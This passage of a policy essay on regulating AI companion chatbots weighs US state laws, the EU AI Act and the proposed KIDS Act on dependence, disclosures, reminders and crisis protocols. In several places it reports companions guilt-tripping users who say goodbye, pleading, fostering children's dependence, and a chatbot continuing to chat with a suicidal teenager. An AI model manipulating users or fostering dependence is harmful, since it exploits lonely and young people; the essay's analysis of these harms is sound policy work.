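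Supporters of a single federal standard reasonably complain that state rules differ. A provider that wants to offer one companion nationwide would have to combine New York's limit on memory, Washington's rule on purchases and Oregon's rule on rewards, or build separate versions. But a federal law that removed the state lists without replacing them would leave guilt-tripping to the consumer laws that handle it poorly. In late October 2026, ABC News reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI and that Trump had warned states not to do so. Unless Congress or a court steps in, all three state lists will take effect on January 1, 2027.

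## Can a rule forbid an effect, such as dependence, without listing its causes?

A list such as New York's covers only the tactics its drafters thought of and any that the attorney general adds later. European lawmakers have mostly tried to forbid results instead. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation that causes significant harm, and the proposed KIDS Act would ban chatbot designs likely to make children emotionally dependent. China also forbids providers from inducing dependence. Connecticut has mixed the two approaches in a law that lists harmful interactions but not the design features that lead to them.

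### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain AI practices since February 2025, and two of the bans could apply to companions. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority has to establish every element, so a provider can defeat a case by rebutting any one of them.

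In a report written with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris interprets "purposefully" as referring to the product's intended use, not to what the developer had in mind. On this reading, the company must install safeguards that stop the product from drifting into other uses, and the word would not excuse a model just because it learned to plead with users during training. The article's wording gives this reading some support, because it covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. Intended use is still an awkward test for a general-purpose chatbot, because a company that sells one for homework and office work can say that it never meant anyone to fall in love with it.

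Article 5(1)(b) protects fewer people than it appears to. According to BEUC, the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans require a person to belong to one of the vulnerable groups that the article names, so loneliness and grief do not count. Yet lonely and grieving people are among the most likely to want an AI companion. A provider that raised its fee for a user whose mother had just died would be exploiting her in the ordinary sense, but probably not in the legal one. Article 5(1)(a) covers everybody, so it could still protect her, but only if the provider had also used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

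Under Article 5(1)(a), a technique distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A randomised experiment can provide good evidence that a tactic changes what people do, as the farewell study did. Significant harm is harder to show. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act referred to physical or psychological harm. The final text does not specify a type, and the guidelines count physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. BEUC complains in its report's summary that the threshold often excludes psychological harm, but its analysis in the report makes the narrower complaint that psychological harm counts only when it is severe.

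The guidelines give one example of a companion that is likely to cause significant harm and one of a companion that is not. As BEUC interprets them, the harmful one both manipulates users and makes them dependent or addicted, which can lead to self-harm or harm to others. BEUC objects that this tolerates manipulation up to a point. It does, but a ban with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover needs some threshold. A companion that responds to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty therefore probably remains legal under Article 5, since an extra minute of chatting is hardly significant harm.

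Milder manipulation falls under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, which does not require significant harm. But the directive concerns decisions about buying and using products, and it normally judges a practice by its effect on a reasonably well-informed average consumer. BEUC thinks the directive could apply to advertising such as Character.AI's former slogan, "AI that feels alive", but finds it weak against manipulation built into a product's design.

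No authority appears to have enforced Article 5 against an AI companion by early December 2026. Recent European action, such as the Replika fine, has relied on data protection law. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) argues that the AI Act's prohibitions focus on workplaces and schools and ignore intimate settings. That is true of the ban on inferring emotions, which covers biometric data such as faces and voices but not typed messages. The manipulation bans, however, apply at home as well as at work. Goutbeek better explains why enforcement is difficult: many of the harms happen in private conversations, outside the product's intended use, and affect some users much more than others.

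### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote for the European Parliament's research service that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* followed on September 17. Because it is a proposed regulation, it would apply in every member state without national legislation (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it and may change it.

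Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". An authority would not need to prove a manipulative technique, a distorted decision or significant harm. It could act before any child had become dependent, because the rule requires only that dependency be likely.

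The rule does restrict causes in one way, by requiring that the dependence come from a simulated relationship. It therefore does not cover a pupil who cannot write an essay without a chatbot. It probably also does not cover an adult-style assistant that displaces conversations with parents simply because it answers faster than they do.

The main attraction of a rule against an effect is that it can cover a pattern of behavior. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them, promises always to be there, and suggests coming back to talk whenever the child feels misunderstood. A kind relative could say any of these things. Over several months, though, the messages might teach the child to take every worry to the companion instead of a parent. An inspector who checked each reply separately against a list of banned behaviors might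 find nothing seriously wrong.

Roeingh sees a gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly address how providers train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, humanlike behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. The gap seems small, because if training makes a model possessive, that is a system behaviour, and the provider must remove it by whatever method works. Leaving the method open is one of the advantages of regulating effects.

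The rule is less clear about how much friendliness it would allow. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads the text more narrowly, as targeting only the design choices that turn companionship into dependency. The quoted wording supports Roeingh's reading, but a provider deciding whether to give its chatbot a name and a sense of humour would want to know which view the regulator takes.

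Other parts of Article 14 are more specific. A provider that embeds a chatbot in a social network, video platform or game may not activate the chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and must make opting out easy. Snapchat's My AI would have to change, because when the Sciences Po clinic tested it in the winter of 2025–26, Snapchat enabled it automatically and pinned it to the top of the chat list, as if it were one of the user's friends. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that children under 13 could use chatbots only through tools that let parents enable and control access.

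Providers would also have to assess a system's risks before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Micro and small enterprises, which EU law generally defines as those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than 10 million euros in turnover or assets, are exempt from the monitoring. This exemption is questionable because a small team can run an app with a very large number of young users, and because monitoring is the duty most likely to reveal dependence if it takes months to develop.

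### The memory problem

Article 14 also bars chatbots, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis of them, in later ones. According to the proposal's explanatory text, persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns of interaction. Roeingh adds that if a companion recalls yesterday's argument, a favourite song or a recurring fear, it can seem like someone who knows the child. Without that memory, the companion should feel more like a series of separate chats.

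Limiting a chatbot's memory, as New York does, can also be dangerous, because the chatbot may fail to connect a boy's mention of suicide with his question about painkillers the next day. Unlike New York's limit, the European proposal explicitly allows a system to reuse earlier conversations where safety requires it.

The safety exception is hard to apply because a provider cannot always tell in advance which information will matter. A statement such as "I want to die" is easy to flag. But a girl may also be in danger if she mentions one day that she can't sleep, a few days later that she has given away her games, and then that nobody would miss her. The provider can notice this only by connecting the three conversations, which requires storing and analysing a good deal of what she says. The exception could therefore lead providers to build up the store of sensitive information that the memory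 rule was meant to prevent.

A sensible solution would separate the memory used for safety from the memory used for conversation. One part of the system could keep a short record of warning signs for a limited time and use it only to make the chatbot more careful or to offer help. The character the girl talks to would not have access to the rest of her history, and nobody could use the record to advertise to her or draw her back to the app. A message like "I've been worrying about you since last night" may be meant to keep her safe, but a companion would write the same thing to deepen an attachment. The chatbot could instead ask directly whether she is safe and encourage her to call someone, without claiming to have worried.

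The words "by default" suggest that someone may switch memory back on. That would help pupils such as those with dyslexia, but much depends on who controls the setting. If 12-year-olds can turn memory on with one tap, many will do so when a companion writes "I wish I could remember you tomorrow". Parental control would be safer, though it might deter a teenager who wants help with something she cannot tell her parents.

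Providers may also try to get around the rule by keeping a single conversation open for months, so that nothing in it counts as "earlier". New York's law prevents this by cutting off personal information after twelve hours, even within one session. The European rule needs a similar limit.

The month-long British trial found that memory had little effect on attachment, at least in adults. For now, privacy is therefore a stronger reason than dependence to limit an AI's memory of a child's conversations.

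### Connecticut's capability test

Under Connecticut's 2026 law, which takes effect in 2027, the test is whether it is reasonably foreseeable that a companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions with minors. The test therefore covers what a chatbot could do as well as what it has done. According to Tobey and colleagues, the list of interactions is broader than in the other state laws. It includes offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions. The law covers any bot that simulates human conversation, except business tools and other narrow uses.

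This avoids the hardest problem with a ban on dependence, which is proving that a child became dependent or suffered any other lasting effect. An investigator could open a test account, pose as a 14-year-old and save the replies. If the companion readily offers therapy, the saved replies show that it can, and the only remaining question is whether the provider should have foreseen it.

The word "capable" is a problem even when no teenager is trying to defeat the safeguards. Suppose a well-designed chatbot encourages disordered eating in one of every 100,000 conversations with teenagers. If it has a million conversations with teenagers a day, this will happen about ten times daily, and the provider can foresee it despite its safeguards. Washington's reasonable-measures standard could protect the provider here, but Connecticut's wording, read literally, would not.

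California Governor Gavin Newsom had already rejected a similar test in October 2025, when he vetoed AB 1064. The bill would have barred companies from offering children companions that were foreseeably capable of listed harms. These included encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual interactions and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. The Bennett School reports that Newsom wrote that California could not prepare young people for a future full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether".

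The bill did not explicitly ban children's use, but Newsom's reading was reasonable, because no provider can promise that a language model will never produce a forbidden reply. Connecticut's courts could soften the state's test by reading "reasonably foreseeable" to mean foreseeable in a teenager's ordinary use, not after prolonged attempts to defeat the safeguards. If they don't, cautious companies may stop serving minors in Connecticut. A clearer law would have forbidden companions likely to produce the listed interactions when minors use them in foreseeable ways.

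### When does attachment become dependence?

Under Article 14, providers and regulators must decide how much attachment is too much. Roeingh accepts that a child may return to the same companion, confide in it and find comfort without obvious harm. In Roeingh's view, the gray area begins when the companion acts upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls the child away from other people. These are sensible warning signs, but they all describe the companion's behavior rather than its effect on the child, so a regulator who relied on them would in effect be enforcing a list of forbidden tactics.

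Signs of dependence in the child are harder to use. Galissaire describes a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, commissioned by the think tank interface. Among users of AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like. Galissaire warns that this is not evidence of addiction, and the comparison with general-purpose AI supports the warning, since 45% of its users said the same. A standard that treated unwanted time as dependence would count much of the internet as causing it. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all those surveyed, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

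"Likely" is ambiguous too. Imagine a companion that makes one child in 500 seriously dependent. It is unlikely to harm any particular child, but among five million young users it would harm about 10,000. An authority would want to call that a violation, and the provider would answer that its product is safe for 99.8% of children. EU consumer law judges a practice aimed at a vulnerable group by its effect on the group's average member, which would favour the provider. When a product can severely harm a small share of children, it would be better to consider both how many become dependent and how badly they are affected. The child's age should matter as well, since the same companion may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

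*Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that such lines are hard to draw and that reasonable people will disagree about them, so rules may restrict too many good uses or too little harmful content. This is a fair criticism of standards that let each company decide where the line falls. Cautious providers will remove warmth that helps children, and others will treat any attachment short of a breakdown as normal. The objection is weaker as an argument against having any standard, because courts and regulators apply words such as "unfair" and "reasonable" every day, usually guided by examples that have built up over time.

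### Who must prove it?

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said the KIDS Act was "reversing the burden of proof", so platforms must show they are safe by design. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that companies would submit compliance plans and have an independent auditor examine new products and services. Investigations would have to finish within 90 days, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

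Reversing the burden of proof would be a big change from a lawsuit like the Raines', in which the family has to prove what ChatGPT did to their son. It is also practical, because the provider holds the conversation records and can run tests that an outsider cannot. But LaCasse describes the reversed burden as applying to very large online platforms, an EU legal category made up mostly of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A companion inside a huge social network would be covered, but a smaller app devoted entirely to companionship might not be, even if its users were much more attached to it.

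It is also very difficult to prove that something does not cause dependence. If a company followed 2,000 children and none became dependent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. In practice, a provider would have to show that it had looked properly for dependence and dealt with what it found, which is a duty of care more than a proof of safety. Goutbeek also points out that EU law would classify a chatbot as a medical device if these harms were studied in a clinical setting, which blocks some of the research regulators need.

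The "should have known" standard would fit here too. A provider can be expected to act on its own trial results, but it cannot know before launch how a friendly, well-behaved companion will affect a child over two years. It would be fair to punish the provider for ignoring signs of that effect once they appeared, but not for failing to predict it.

### Filling in the standard

A regulator can make a vague duty more precise without a new law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to keep minors safe. Dreyer calls this very vague and says platforms got a clearer idea of what it required only when the Commission published guidelines in the summer of 2025. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, describes the guidelines as more than 60 pages of recommendations, such as making children's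 accounts private by default and switching off features that can lead to excessive use. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the KIDS Act would make some of them so.

Regulators can also act on broad duties. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's recommendation system. This is encouraging for supporters of effect-based rules, but the finding is not final, and TikTok was already enormous when the Commission made it. Guidance has limits too. The AI Act guidelines have included examples about companions since February 2025, but apparently no case against a companion has followed. A companion's worst behaviour may appear only in one person's private chats, so it could be harder to detect than infinite scroll, which anyone can see by opening TikTok.

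The KIDS Act's social media provisions suggest a better method. As Galissaire explains, Article 9 forbids designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, and names several, including endless feeds and notifications that draw children back. Providers know what they must remove, and the general wording also covers new designs of the same kind. A similar list for companions could include pleading with a child who says goodbye and telling a child that nobody else understands her. The Commission could put these examples in the law or in guidelines, but the law would be better for tactics that are already well documented.

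Clearer duties would also help because several regulators may be responsible for the same product. National authorities and the Commission would supervise companions and chatbots through the AI Act's system and social networks through the Digital Services Act's, so Snapchat and its chatbot could answer to different officials. LaCasse quotes the European branch of the trade association CCIA as saying that such overlap and duplication weaken protection. In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, supports putting companions and chatbots in one framework for protecting children. It asks for protections that are clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable.

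Article 14 does not protect adults. For them, BEUC's report proposes that the AI Act recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation, without requiring physical harm, and impose stricter duties on the most immersive companions. The guidelines already count psychological harm, so the first change would mainly remove doubt. Adding grief and loneliness to the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) would probably protect more people.

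The report also recommends a liability law that makes it easier for victims to prove their case and get compensation for psychological damage. For the smaller manipulations that Article 5 allows, it recommends banning addictive features and exploitative personalisation through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission is preparing. That would give European adults some of the protection that American states have so far given only to children.

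## Do disclosures, reminders and crisis protocols protect people?

Laws that New York and California passed in 2025 give adults some protection when they use AI companions. The laws require notices that the companion is software, reminders during long chats, and a crisis protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The crisis protocols may well save lives, but there is little evidence that the notices and reminders make anyone less dependent.

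### The New York and California laws

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. To qualify, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, expect the condition about unprompted questions to exclude the most products, since a chatbot that waits for users to bring up their feelings may fall outside the law.

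New York requires providers of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* prohibits offering a companion without a crisis protocol. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and penalties of up to $15,000 a day go to a suicide prevention fund.

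California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which Eichen and Leong think will include many general-purpose chatbots. Providers must tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. They must always tell users they know to be minors, and must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Providers must also have a crisis protocol for users of all ages and publish its details.

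SB 243 also lets users who can show that a violation injured them sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A family could make a reasonable argument if a companion kept chatting after a girl said she wanted to die and never mentioned a hotline. Their case would be much weaker if the provider had only left out a break reminder, because nobody has shown that the reminder would have changed anything. Complying with SB 243 does not protect a provider from other claims, so a family could still sue over a defective design, as the Raines did.

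Other lawmakers have chosen different intervals. The table draws on the statutes, Eichen and Leong's comparison and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). It also includes Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026, and the GUARD Act, a federal bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in April, according to a statement from the sponsor's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, lists the bill's interval as about 30 minutes.

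| Law or bill | Adults | Users known to be minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start, then every 3 hours | Same as adults |
| California | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Every 3 hours, with advice to take a break |
| Washington (from 2027) | At the start, then every 3 hours | At the start, then every hour |
| Hawaii | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Every hour or a permanent label, with advice to take a break |
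| EU AI Act | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Same as adults |
| GUARD Act (bill) | At the start, then about every 30 minutes | Bans companions for minors |

The New York, California and Washington laws do not define a "continuing" interaction. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes at breakfast, at lunch, after work and in bed spends more than two and a half hours a day with it. If "continuing" means unbroken, that person will never see a reminder timed to appear after three hours.

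### What a notice can change

Alex Bores, who later sponsored New York's list of banned features, explained the purpose of the reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment".

A notice is more likely to help people who mistake a companion for a human. Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who set out to meet Meta's "Big sis Billie", might have stayed at home if he had understood that Billie was software. But a notice does little good if the companion then claims to be a real person. The Washington State Legislature addressed this by requiring reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the notice.

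Many people who know they are talking to an AI still become attached to it. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), many participants recognised that the AI was artificial but still described its care and understanding as emotionally genuine. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion. When an update made it colder, the user felt something like grief, despite knowing that it was not human. Such accounts don't establish how common this attachment is, but they show that knowing a companion is artificial does not reliably prevent it.

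Knowing that a companion is software may even make people more attached. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or spread gossip at school, and that confiding builds closeness (described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*).

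Two experiments published in the summer of 2026 tested notices directly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that took their side. One group saw a permanent banner with the words "This chatbot is AI, not human." A second group saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A third group saw that warning and also read that such agreement could harm their relationships and wellbeing. A control group saw no banner.

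The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The stronger warnings reduced trust in the chatbot and made people slightly less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. But people remained about as sure that they had been right, were no more willing to apologise or make amends, and felt just as understood and cared for. The results don't rule out a small benefit from the warnings, a drop of up to a fifth of a standard deviation in people's belief that they were right.

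The lower interest in returning is the most encouraging result on dependence, but people reported it after only one conversation, with a chatbot they had not chosen. Existing users may be harder to deter. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 827 companion users who widely acknowledged the risk of dependency and were using companions anyway.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, studied political persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, with one of three levels of disclosure:

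| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, at least 98% said afterward that they had talked to one, and almost 30% of those without a label falsely remembered seeing one. The fuller disclosure revealed the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instructions to hide its goal. People who saw this disclosure rated the conversation as more manipulative and argued back more.

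A companion that recommends a sponsor's product could carry a similar disclosure, and users would learn far more from "this companion earns a commission if you buy" than from "this companion is an AI". The method is less suited to emotional manipulation that a model picked up in training, because the provider may not have given any instruction that could be disclosed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the notices. The warning might also work less well against a friendly companion that someone has known for a year than it did against a political campaign.

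### Can reminders hurt people?

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about isolated users. If a companion is the only thing that makes someone feel less alone, repeated reminders that it isn't human may make that person lonelier. They cite studies in which people felt supported by a chatbot and were sad that it was not a person. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts about Character.AI, also found that a chatbot's artificial nature could be painful.

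The researchers' most serious concern is that a reminder could encourage suicide in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They cite a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. The message is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a reminder caused the wish. The researchers base their argument on related research, and they call for studies of when reminders help and when providers should pause them.

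Reminders on a fixed timer are hard to defend if their argument is even partly right. One could interrupt a teenager with "I am not human" just as she begins to describe being abused. Providers could avoid this by giving the notice at the start and keeping a small label on the screen. Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska let providers use a permanent label instead of timed reminders for minors, according to Eichen and Leong. The banner experiment suggests that a label won't reduce attachment either, but a label informs people without interrupting a painful conversation.

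People also have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing changes their behavior. Children need separate study, because both experiments tested adults and a young child may be unsure whether a companion is alive.

### Suggesting a break

A break reminder is meant to end a long session, or at least make the user notice how long it has been. New York does not require its reminder to mention breaks, but *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, a state announcement reposted by Flack Broadcasting, presents it as a way to "interrupt extended use". No published experiment seems to have measured whether break reminders shorten conversations with chatbots or reduce dependence on them.

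OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, before either state's law took effect. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that the company says it measures success by return visits, not session length. A provider with that goal loses little by suggesting a break if the user comes back. Dependence can also take the form of twenty short visits a day, which reminders in long sessions would miss.

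The companion's messages may also work against the reminder. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that ended every turn with another question. When one man told his companion he felt a bit down, it comforted him until he felt better, then asked him to tell it more and said it had all the time for him. Another companion wished its user a good day at school and asked to hear all about it that night. Users of such companions get a break reminder every three hours but an invitation to keep talking in nearly every message. Requiring companions to stop asking questions after a break reminder would at least keep their messages from contradicting it.

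### How a crisis protocol works

Under a crisis protocol, software first checks the user's messages for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. California and several other states require evidence-based detection methods, and Eichen and Leong interpret this as ruling out simple keyword filters. When the software finds a sign, the provider must refer the user to help, such as the 988 crisis hotline in the United States. Some laws also require the provider to prevent the companion from encouraging or describing self-harm.

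Referring users to crisis services may not be enough to protect them. If ChatGPT suggested these services to Adam Raine as often as OpenAI says, the system repeatedly detected that he was in danger, and the conversations continued. New York and California do not expressly require anything further when a user ignores a referral. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, as Tobey and colleagues explain. Escalation could mean changing how the chatbot responds or having a trained person take over. In Oregon, providers must draw on clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot intervenes if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts.

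Detection misses some suicidal people because they only hint at what they mean. A man might write only that his family could use the insurance money. A provider can make its detector more sensitive, but the detector will then flag more people who are in no danger. Suppose a million people use a companion in a day and 1,000 of them express suicidal thoughts. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones.

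False alarms on that scale are tolerable if the user only sees a hotline number, which someone who isn't at risk can ignore, but they would be disastrous if every alert sent police to the user's home. Providers should therefore offer a referral on fairly weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before contacting anyone else. Teenagers might also stop confiding if they expected every dark remark to reach their parents.

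Crises are harder to detect and respond to in long conversations. A detector that reads one message at a time can miss warning signs spread over weeks. The same problem complicates Europe's proposed memory rule. The companion also bases its replies on the conversation so far, so hundreds of hopeless messages may make its replies hopeless too. OpenAI has acknowledged this weakness in its own safeguards. It is serious because the people who talk to a companion for hours are often those who most need the protocol.

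California's reporting rule will reveal little about these failures. From July 1, 2027, providers must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. A company that reports 40,000 referrals might have many users in distress or an oversensitive detector. The figures would be far more useful alongside the number of users and an estimate of how many people the detector missed, but SB 243 limits the report to items that include neither.

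### Protection from dependence itself

Crisis protocols address the worst outcomes of using a companion. They can help people who are not dependent on it, but they do nothing for a dependent user who never mentions self-harm. Disclosures protect people from being deceived into thinking a companion is human. Only break reminders address heavy use directly, and they are the least tested of the three.

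To address dependence, a rule would have to make providers respond to a person's use over time. A provider could show users their total hours for the week and let them set a limit that the companion may not argue against. China's rules come closer to this than the American ones because they require a reminder after two hours and a warning to users who show signs of dependence. Any limit should probably take effect gradually. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, one user described a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable.

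## Should the rules cover adults and general-purpose chatbots, or only children and companions?

A 15-year-old might start using a general-purpose chatbot, marketed to pupils as a homework helper, for algebra in September and by December be talking to it every night about her parents' divorce. Whether a law protects her depends on how it defines the product. If she were 45, it would also depend on whether the law covers adults. The law should probably ban manipulative tactics in every chatbot that can talk about anything, whatever the user's age, and reserve stricter limits, such as a ban on romantic characters, for children.

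### When does a homework helper become a companion?

Some laws define a companion by its purpose. New York's 2025 law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for" uses such as research or technical assistance, while California's law excludes systems "used only for" such purposes. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) conclude in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT but that New York's may not. The homework helper's provider could cite its marketing to claim New York's exclusion, even if many pupils confide in the product.

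Under a purpose test, companies know before launch which rules apply to them, but they also have a reason to describe a friendly chatbot as a productivity tool. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies want state rules worded to exempt some of their key products.

Other definitions depend on how humanlike the chatbot's behavior is. When Senator Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), it covered chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship or therapy. The current version covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by showing lasting affection, engaging with the user's emotional disclosures, or keeping up a persona that they present as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

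This fits the risk better, because the homework helper counts as a companion once it starts acting like one. But the bill also requires an age check before anyone uses a companion, and the provider cannot know in advance which pupils will want to talk about a divorce. The provider might check everybody's age, or make the chatbot change the subject whenever a pupil is upset. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language overly broad.

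A law can also cover any chatbot able to hold an open-ended conversation, as New York's 2026 feature ban does. Such a law protects the girl as soon as she asks her first algebra question, and nobody has to decide when the chatbot changed from a helper into a companion.

| Law or bill | Main test | Homework helper in September | Homework helper in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | Purpose | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
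| California's SB 243 | Purpose, with a narrow exclusion | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| GUARD Act (bill) | Humanlike behavior | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| New York's 2026 feature ban | Open-ended conversation | Covered | Covered |

The broadest definition works well only if it places light duties on harmless tools. For example, an AI maths tutor can do its job without pleading with pupils to stay, but it would be much less useful to a dyslexic pupil if the rules stopped it from remembering the dyslexia.

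China's 2026 rule covers services that sustain emotional interaction and exempts work assistants and research tools that do not. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* finds that the rule leaves much of this judgment to providers. The largest companies responded by closing customized characters but did not change their general-purpose assistants. A study bot that a child had come to treat as a friend could therefore have kept operating as before.

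The rules should also cover general-purpose chatbots. Using OpenAI's figures, Fraser and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT has more than a million conversations a week that involve suicidal thoughts or intent. A sensible law would apply basic bans on manipulation to all open-ended chatbots. It could add heavier duties for a provider that offers lasting characters, or whose assistant is used by many people as a confidant, according to the provider's own records.

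### Protecting children first

Children have the strongest claim to protection. They are still learning how relationships work and have less practice at recognizing when someone is taking advantage of them. Fraser and colleagues also point out that societies already keep children away from alcohol and gambling without much controversy. American courts accept limits for minors that they would reject for adults, although the First Amendment still applies. The case for protecting children rests more on what is known about child development than on trials of AI companions.

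The GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. It would also allow fines of up to $250,000 per offense for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that engage minors in sexual conduct or push them toward suicide. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office, and sent it to the full Senate on May 11. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

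Congress has other options. A July proposal would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In August another Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the four proposals conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless".

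A complete ban would remove the worst companions from children's lives, but it would also remove some help. Just Security cites a June 2026 study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those who had asked found the advice helpful. People can find bad advice helpful, but a 17-year-old who is afraid to tell his parents he is gay may have good reasons to talk to a chatbot first, and the GUARD Act's broad definition could make chatbots refuse that conversation.

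In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video platforms, unless parents give permission. Its consumer protection committee had backed this by 32 votes to 5 in October, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in 2026, would require parental control of chatbot access only for children under 13.

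### Australia's clause on emotional intimacy

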